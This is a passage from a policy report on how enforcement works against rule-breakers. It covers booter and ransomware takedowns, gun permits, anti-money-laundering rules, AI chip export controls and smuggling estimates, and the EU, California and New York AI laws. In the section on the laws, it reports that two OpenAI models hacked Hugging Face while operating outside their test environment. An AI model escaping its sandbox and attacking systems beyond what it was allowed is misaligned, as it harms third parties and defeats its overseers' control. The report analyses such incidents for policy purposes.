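The seizures shrank individual booters much more than the trade as a whole. The sites that returned after the first wave drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, and 23 booters never came back. Some operators advertised their source code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. But two major booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and small new ones took up much of the remaining demand.

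Ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, are richer and more professional than most booters. LockBit's ransomware was the most widely used in the world in 2022. Agencies from 12 countries took over its infrastructure in Operation Cronos, the culmination of enforcement efforts in 2023 and 2024. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that the group's revenue fell by almost 80%, but adds that LockBit relaunched and stayed active throughout 2024. The fall was a serious loss for LockBit, but it doesn't show that victims as a whole paid 80% less, because LockBit's partners could have moved to other groups.

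### Permits to buy a gun

The slogan that criminals ignore laws is most familiar from arguments about guns. Some American states require a background check, in which the authorities look up a buyer's record when he tries to buy. Others have a permit-to-purchase law, which requires him to get a licence first. In either case, a criminal can try to find a seller who doesn't run the check or ask for the licence.

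Connecticut introduced gun permits in 1995. To estimate the effect, researchers compared gun homicides there up to 2005 with those in a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble the real one before the law. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, reports that the law was associated with a 40% reduction. An unweighted comparison with the other states showed a smaller reduction, so 40% is probably a high estimate.

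Missouri provides a test in the opposite direction because it repealed its permit law in 2007. Daniel Webster and colleagues (2014) estimated that gun homicides then rose by nearly a quarter. But Missouri may have been changing in other ways. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* compares suicides among young people there with those in a synthetic Missouri built from other states, and finds that non-gun suicides among young adults were already higher in the real state from 2006, before the repeal.

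Since 1991, California has required background checks on private gun sales as well as shop sales, and has barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) compared the state with a synthetic control built from other states and found no net change in gun homicides or gun suicides over the next ten years.

Both results can be right even if criminals don't obey permit laws. Getting a permit often involves the police before any seller stands to lose a sale, and it may deter people who buy guns for someone else. A check at the point of sale relies more on private sellers, who can easily skip it. This explanation is plausible, but these studies don't test it directly.

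*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* also finds lower gun homicide rates in states that require permits. But it points out another weakness in comparing states, which is that falling gun homicides may make a state more likely to pass permit laws.

Displacement is a problem here too, since guns used in crimes in strict states often come from nearby states with laxer laws. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* finds that from 2000 to 2019, permit laws were associated with fewer gun deaths in neighbouring states as well. The study can't establish cause, but it doesn't support the idea that displacement cancelled the benefit, since neighbouring states would then be expected to have more gun deaths.

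### A hundred dollars spent for every dollar recovered

The international standards that the shell-company tests examined also require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol asks whether these rules are the world's least effective policy experiment. By his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance.

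Recovered money is a poor measure of success, though. If a bank's report helps to convict a drug trafficker but the police never find his money, the case adds nothing to the $3 billion. The figure also leaves out anyone who gave up on a crime because the proceeds would be too hard to spend. Pol himself argues in *Anti-money laundering* that the proper test is whether the rules reduce serious crime. He complains that governments never set measurable goals for this, so after thirty years they still can't show that the regime has succeeded.

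The deterrent effect would have to be large to justify the cost. Suppose each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm to everyone else. The rules would then have to prevent $300 billion of crime a year to pay for themselves, so crime would have to be about 10% higher without them. If each dollar of criminal income did three dollars of harm, about 3% would be enough. Nobody has measured the deterrent effect well enough to say whether it reaches either figure.

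Other assessments are less scathing than Pol's but not encouraging. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) assessed the American regime in several ways and found it complicated, expensive and apparently far from effective, though they acknowledge that effectiveness is hard to measure. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, notes that financial crime persists even as reporting increases.

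When PayPal acted against booters, it closed accounts that it could link to a particular illegal service, whereas anti-money-laundering rules require banks to find unknown criminals among millions of ordinary customers. The banks' task is much harder, and a bank can satisfy its regulator by filing reports whether or not anyone uses them.

### Paperwork, supplies, arrests and watching

Paperwork rules have the weakest record. Of the 25 retail-level precursor rules in Giommoni and colleagues' review, such as purchase limits and logbooks for cold medicine, 7 were effective. Five of the 10 wholesale rules were effective, as were both closures of companies that diverted chemicals. With so few cases, the gap between retail and wholesale rules could be chance. But the failures had causes in common. Some rules covered chemicals that producers weren't using, others affected only small operations,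 and others failed because suppliers found new sources or routes. The gun permits suggest that paperwork can do more when an official has to approve the buyer before a sale.

Cutting off supplies had the largest and fastest effects. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Adam Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, credited the success they studied to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They warned that it might be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin, whose supplies are less centralised. The later cocaine results suggest that they may have been too pessimistic, provided that regulators can find a chemical the producers can't easily replace.

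The evidence on arrests and punishment is mixed. Collier and colleagues cite a study by Isak Ladegaard, who found that severe, well-publicised sentences seemed to increase online drug markets' revenue. They also cite research showing that Operation Onymous, a police action against such markets, reduced the number of active dealers for about two months. Arrests can still stop an operator from relaunching the next day, so they may be more useful for prolonging the effect of a seizure than for deterring others. Weak deterrence fits Becker's model if most offenders still think they are unlikely to be caught.

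The effect of monitoring is harder to isolate, because police usually combine it with other measures. Before the 2022 seizures, researchers working with the police checked every week which booters were active and ranked them by size, which helped the police choose targets. The evidence is clearer for aircraft hijacking. Dugan and colleagues studied hijackings from 1931 to 2003 and found that metal detectors and increased enforcement reduced them, while tighter screening of baggage and customers did not. A metal detector doesn't rely on the passenger's honesty, and a guard can stop him on the spot, whereas reports of suspicious transactions often reach the authorities after the money has moved.

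### Chemicals run out, but software doesn't

A methamphetamine producer uses up his precursors with each batch and has to keep buying more, which is why closing a few suppliers could disrupt the market so quickly. Running an AI model does not use it up, so a malicious developer who has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if its supplier is shut down.

In this respect a model is more like a booter's source code. An operator whose domain was seized still had his software, so he could buy a new domain and be back within hours. But he couldn't copy his audience, which is why the revived sites had so few visitors. A criminal who sells access to a harmful AI model would have the same weakness, since he needs hosting, a way to take payments and customers who can find him. Seizures of this kind would barely affect someone who runs the model privately.

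Chips fall somewhere between chemicals and software. Their supply is at least as concentrated as that of the precursors in 1995, but training runs don't use them up. A developer whose supply was cut off could keep using the chips he already owns for years, so the cutoff would probably take effect much more slowly than the precursor closures did. The effect could also last longer, because building a rival chip industry takes more time than finding a new smuggling route for cold medicine. In the short term, the main displacement risk is that the developer turns to smugglers or rents chips abroad.

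Booters launch thousands of attacks a week, so even six quieter weeks spare many people. But a malicious developer planning one very destructive act may carry it out six weeks later. In that case, the disruption helps only if the authorities use those weeks to find him or protect his targets.

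## Export controls on AI chips and the smuggling they provoked

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing in AI to the closure of the methamphetamine suppliers. Since 2022 the United States has used them to try to keep the best chips from Chinese developers, whether or not those developers care about American law. Most buyers of smuggled chips are probably ordinary technology companies, not malicious developers, and they can buy the chips inside China without breaking Chinese law. But the smugglers knowingly break an American rule and go to some trouble to hide it, so smuggling is the best available test of how an AI control holds up against people determined to evade it.

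### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance limits, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed weaker versions, the A800 and H800, that stayed under the limits. These remained legal for a year, during which Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, according to testimony to Congress by the policy analyst Gregory Allen. Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle while they could legally buy chips nearly as good from Nvidia, and Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023.

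Commerce tightened the limits that October, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with them. In April 2025, Commerce began to require a licence for the H20 as well. By then, Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The US government relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

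In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later Washington still allows H200 sales case by case.

The AI Overwatch Act would write a temporary ban on Blackwell exports into law and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The bill's negotiated text of 8 December also included it, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire,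 a former White House official, said the text would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill had not yet become law.

### Estimating the smuggled total

Epoch measured smuggling in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A Blackwell B200 counts as a little more than two. Epoch made one estimate from evidence of chips being diverted from the legal supply chain and another from evidence of resale inside China. Smugglers have to divert a chip before anyone can resell it, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

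The diversion estimate takes three steps:

1. Epoch compiled allegations from indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025. They came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.
2. It reduced that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China.
3. It divided the result by the share of all diverted compute that it thinks journalists and investigators detect.

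Two cases make up almost 90% of the list. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Another 111,000 come from reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves 50,000 unexplained. The missing chips aren't necessarily in China, so Epoch let the number that got there range from zero to 50,000. For Super Micro, it assumed that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion of servers arrived. It then cut the total by about another fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting.

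The third step matters most and has the least evidence. Epoch's central guess is that 25% of diverted compute is detected, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same study gives the upper end as 60%. The guess draws on detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch thinks smuggled chips are easier to detect than some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

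| Assumed detection rate | Total implied by the raw allegations | Total after typical discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The last column uses the midpoints of Epoch's discounts, which reduce the 282,000 to about 150,000. Epoch repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain quantity and got a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is almost the same as the range in the last column, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling stays hidden. CSET's researchers had the same problem when they simulated chip tracking.

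Epoch estimated resales by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Epoch assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range for 2025, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, if 75 sellers handled 1,600 chips each, the total would be 120,000.

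Epoch allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 was also restricted. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, including almost $400 million through a single reseller. Finally, Epoch raised its total by about a fifth to cover companies that arrange their own smuggling without a reseller. The resale method gave a median of 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

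Epoch then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. The combined median was 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, or about as much as the American AI company xAI had at the time.

The combined interval is probably too narrow. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty when their errors are independent, because the errors can partly cancel. But several cases appear in both of Epoch's lists, and both methods rely heavily on what a few newspapers found. The diversion list may also count some servers twice, which would make Epoch's total too high. Epoch treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but in December prosecutors alleged that part of the Super Micro scheme served Megaspeed and its customers.

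### Three estimates and a gap in the customs records

Two earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) concluded that smuggling on this scale significantly undermines the controls. As part of its evidence, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. If the sellers were telling the truth about their stock, they had around 100,000 H100s in total, though CNAS (2025) calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

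The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also argues for a know-your-customer scheme, because the US government can't otherwise know how Chinese companies are getting round its rules. Epoch converted all three estimates to H100-equivalents:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, extended by ChinaTalk | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
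| Epoch | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Most of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more of the older H100s. The totals are closer when measured in number of chips, at 466,000 for Epoch and 378,000 for the other two.

These three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS, including the range for chips per seller. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical Chinese seller handles, all three estimates share the error.

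Customs records are a more useful check because they don't depend on journalists or brokers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a September 2026 analysis of trade between Malaysia and China. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This is plausible because smugglers have to deceive Malaysian officials but have much less reason to lie to Chinese customs.

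The mismatch could also have innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could produce the same gap. If the whole $3 billion gap is smuggling, it would buy about 120,000 to 170,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in Epoch's case list. This single route would then account for a fifth to a quarter of Epoch's central estimate, which would make the lowest totals in its range less plausible.

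### Charges, pleas and penalties

Most of the cases behind these numbers are still allegations. The main exception in Epoch's list is Hao Global, a Texas company at the centre of an investigation the US Justice Department called Operation Gatekeeper. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. According to the plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China, about 1% of the chips in Epoch's list.

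The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, sales manager Steven Chang and contractor Willy Sun with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers the front company ordered ended up there.

Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. His plea does not prove the case against the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is at large in Taiwan, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro,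 which dismissed Sun and cut ties with the others.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced that prosecutors had added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, on 8 December 2026. They allege that he used his own companies to hide who the servers were for, and that some customers had ties to the Chinese military. One of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to prosecutors quoted in AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If that is true, this chip case comes closest to involving a state that wants compute for weapons.

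EconoTimes reviewed five American prosecutions with 14 defendants in total. In one, the court excluded key evidence. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August and allege that 74 of 130 advanced servers entered China.

The authorities are slow to find these schemes. In October, for example, they arrested Greg Lui, a Californian dealer, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one alleged order of 27 servers for $7.6 million. At that price, and with the usual eight chips in each server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips. Epoch's list, published five months before the arrest, included none of them. Epoch had expected some investigations to be under way in secret, and this may have been one of them.

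The sellers' own checks often failed. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege they were dummies. Another order, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch lists its 2,400 chips as diverted. The checks had some effect, though. BIS, the agency that enforces the controls, had put a hold on shipments to the alleged front company in the Super Micro case long before the charges became public.

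BIS has only 500 to 600 employees to handle all American export controls, including those on AI chips. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The alleged Super Micro scheme alone was worth more than ten times that amount.

Fines can be large when the offender is an established company. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The fine was twice the value of the equipment, the maximum civil penalty the law allows. A company like that has a reputation and billions of dollars to lose, so it has good reason to avoid a second fine.

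Epoch found that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who buys $100 million of servers stands to gain between $50 million and $100 million. If the fine is twice the servers' value, or $200 million, a risk-neutral smuggler in Becker's model breaks even when his chance of paying it is between 25% and 50%. Epoch's central guess at the detection rate is at the bottom of that range, and detection doesn't always lead to punishment. Some suspects live abroad, and others will have spent the money or moved it. The threat of prison may deter people who can be arrested more than a fine would, but it does little to deter someone who stays in China.

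### What China would have had without the controls

Critics of the controls can point to the scale of the smuggling, which may have supplied a third of China's compute and, at the top of Epoch's range, more than all legal sources combined. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, which could leave the United States with less influence over China's AI industry than it had in 2022. China's decision to restrict imports of the H20 suggests that its government sees an opportunity in the shift to domestic chips. The government also opposes the new American measures, which it described in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

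The smuggled share of China's compute is a poor measure of whether the controls work, because it depends on how much China can buy legally. By Epoch's figures, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, plus 660,000 from smugglers. If stricter rules had cut the legal and domestic supply to 600,000 while smuggling stayed the same, the smuggled share would have risen from about a third to more than half. The controls would have seemed less effective, even though China would have had about a third less compute.

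A better test compares the compute China has with what it would have had without the controls. Nobody can observe the second figure, so any estimate depends on the share of the world's compute that China would otherwise have acquired. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's compute, the world has about 22 million. Nvidia has said that China used to provide 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China would otherwise have acquired 20% of the world's compute, it would have 4.4 million H100-equivalents. It got 1.2 million without smuggling, which left a shortfall of 3.2 million, and the 660,000 smuggled covered only about a fifth of that.

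The controls look much weaker if China would have acquired only 10%. The shortfall would then have been 1 million, and smugglers would have made up two-thirds of it. If they smuggled 1.6 million, the top of Epoch's range, they would have more than made up the shortfall. The 20% figure seems closer to the truth, given Nvidia's past sales and the size of China's technology companies, but this argument depends heavily on it. Some of the shortfall would also have existed without the controls, since China has blocked some of the chips it could legally buy.

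The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge because American restrictions on chips create demand for Chinese ones, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment make them more expensive to produce at scale. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chips also come with buggy and poorly documented software, and Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years. The controls may well speed up the development of China's chip industry eventually, but up to the end of 2025 any such effect was small enough that smugglers could charge up to double the normal price for Western chips.

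The high prices also mean that the controls constrain buyers even when smuggling succeeds. A buyer who pays twice as much gets half as many chips for the same money. He also has to manage without the manufacturer's normal support. Chip smugglers were still charging a premium years after the first controls, whereas the rise in methamphetamine prices lasted only four months.

China's share of world compute stayed small even with the smuggling, at 8% or 9% on these figures. Smugglers may struggle to keep up because the total is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of just the TPUs that Broadcom helps make for Google came to 2 million H100-equivalents, three times Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

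Being short of compute by a factor of two or more seriously handicaps a country trying to match the leading American laboratories, but it is much less of an obstacle to someone pursuing one narrow, destructive project. A government with 1.9 million H100-equivalents can set aside a few thousand for a weapons programme with little effect on its other AI work, so the controls constrain China's total AI effort far more than any particular use of AI.

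### Small jobs, rented machines and published weights

Chip controls apply only to certain countries and buyers, so they don't cover most of the people on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list. A cult in Texas or a criminal in Spain can buy AI chips from an ordinary dealer. Even for China, small shipments are hard to stop. Epoch's list of cases includes a college student with six chips, which could be enough to alter a small open-weight model.

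Until recently the controls also didn't cover rented compute. Chinese companies could generally use restricted chips in data centres outside China, so they could train a model on Blackwells in Malaysia without smuggling anything. Epoch's smuggling estimate doesn't count this. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from the main American cloud providers. The lower bound is about as large as the total smuggled through 2025, and the upper bound is more than ten times that total. These are limits on what could be available after American laboratories have taken their share, and the actual amount is unknown.

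An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes part of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm can no longer avoid the restriction by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The defence bill would go further by requiring the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips.

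The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are mostly exempt. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in South-East Asian data centres. The rule could also help against smuggling, since several of the alleged schemes sent servers to Malaysia or Singapore when exports there needed no licence. Its effect on renting will depend on how officials interpret "significant" and on whether data centres vet their customers carefully. The experiments with shell companies and banks suggest that many data centres won't unless somebody tests them.

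Chip controls and cloud rules can do little about a published model, because a developer may be able to alter it with a handful of chips in a country the controls don't cover. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's government is in a better position than Washington to restrict them at the source. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

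The draft would still leave most open-weight models unrestricted. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. A malicious developer would not need either government's permission to alter one of those models on legally bought chips.

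## AI laws that depend on compliance, and companies that defy them

Export controls put the legal duty on the seller, whereas the main AI laws in Europe and the United States put it on developers, who have to recognise that the law applies to them, write the required documents and report their own accidents. So if any rules constrain only the developers who are willing to comply, these laws should.

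### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers who train above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as California |
| Main duties | Documentation; above the threshold, also risk assessment, testing, cybersecurity and incident reports | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in danger) | Registration, safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
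| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European rules cover the most developers. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, and the Commission's guidelines suggest 10²³ operations as a rough lower limit. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) point out in *Studying AI Act Mentions* that this figure is not binding. Makers of free open-source models below 10²⁵ operations need only a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

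The American threshold of 10²⁶ is ten times Europe's threshold for extra duties, so it covers fewer models. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's law targets catastrophes, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or to cause over $1 billion of damage.

The maximum fine is far higher in the EU than in New York. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the European limit as 3% of turnover, which is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. New York's fines stop at $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Suppose such a company would gain 20 million, in euros or dollars, by hiding a dangerous test result. In Becker's model, the maximum European fine would deter it if the chance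 of punishment were above 1.3%, but a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain. A state could charge several violations at once, and companies care about their reputations, but the American fines alone are trivial for the largest developers.

### Questions, but few penalties

Enforcement has barely begun. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow such requests with evaluations, fines and removal from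 the market where necessary.

One of those incidents showed how much regulators depend on companies' disclosures. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while operating outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). California's law, SB 53, did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill, which the governor vetoed. He considers SB 53's narrower coverage a mistake.

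The agencies are also small. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *Regulating AI Agents* puts base pay for the AI Office's senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, while leading AI companies' European offices pay comparable staff $241,000 to $422,000. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

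Congress could still override the state laws. A bipartisan draft bill would block state rules on AI model development for three years, but nobody had formally introduced it by December, when Newsweek published *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### If a developer never comes forward

If a company with $2 billion in revenue trained a frontier model and didn't register in New York, the attorney general could probably find it from its accounts and advertising, because a company that size can't easily hide its existence. It could still lie about what its models do.

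A criminal group with no declared revenue would not have to register, because registration starts at $500 million in revenue. If it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would still owe transparency and incident reports in both states, and the attorneys general could sue it for failing to file them. But someone would have to find the group first, and an undeclared training run leaves the state with no paperwork to check. Below 10²⁶ operations, the group would owe nothing under either law.

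Someone who alters an open-weight model will usually escape the European rules for model providers too. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a person who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Act also exempts military, defence and national security uses, so it doesn't cover a government's weapons programme. These laws therefore impose no obligations on most of the people on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list.

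The Act does let officials act against a developer who offers a powerful model to the public without declaring it. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and order the provider to withdraw it. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model falls below the compute threshold. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that authorities can sometimes ask online services to cut off people's access to an AI system. That would work against a hidden developer only if the developer relies on a web host.

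The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, even if they move abroad. Foreign providers generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. But the Commission depends on national authorities for any use of physical force, and those authorities were late in getting ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their main contact for enforcement would be. A foreign developer with no European office, assets or customers could lose access to the European market, but that wouldn't hurt a developer who never wanted access.

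### What the laws can still do

These laws probably constrain malicious developers more through the honest developers they regulate than directly. Anyone stealing a leading model has to take it from a company the laws cover. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect them against theft, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how, using access controls, encryption, defences against disloyal staff and simulated attacks. Twenty-four providers have signed the code, but Meta refused. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

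New York's reporting duty has an odd gap. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A company whose model weights were stolen might therefore have no duty to tell the state until someone was hurt, unless the theft met another part of the definition. A warning would be most useful before anyone was hurt.

The laws also create records that outsiders can compare with what a company does. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation. From 2027 California's emergency services office and attorney general must publish annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, according to ZwillGen. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment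 report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but says California will need stronger independent assessment and more information about serious incidents.

A record also makes it risky for a company to lie. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation for false or misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025), and the European Commission can fine a provider that answers its questions incorrectly. Prosecutors may find it easier to prove that a company lied about a test than that it intended harm.

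Employees may be the most likely people to expose a company's lie, and SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Employers must also keep an anonymous reporting channel, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees are protected. The final text covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovered a secret project would have to rely on California's older, general protection for people who report lawbreaking.

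SB 53 also offers whistleblowers little reward. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but only for a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). By contrast, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants a share of the penalty. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers.

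### Does the AI Act deal with misuse?

*Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act for addressing misuse "only indirectly" once a company starts using an AI system. A business that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions and monitor it, but has no general duty to foresee how somebody might hijack or repurpose it. The paper accepts that the Act demands much more of companies that make the most capable models. These companies must assess and reduce the risk that people will use their models for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

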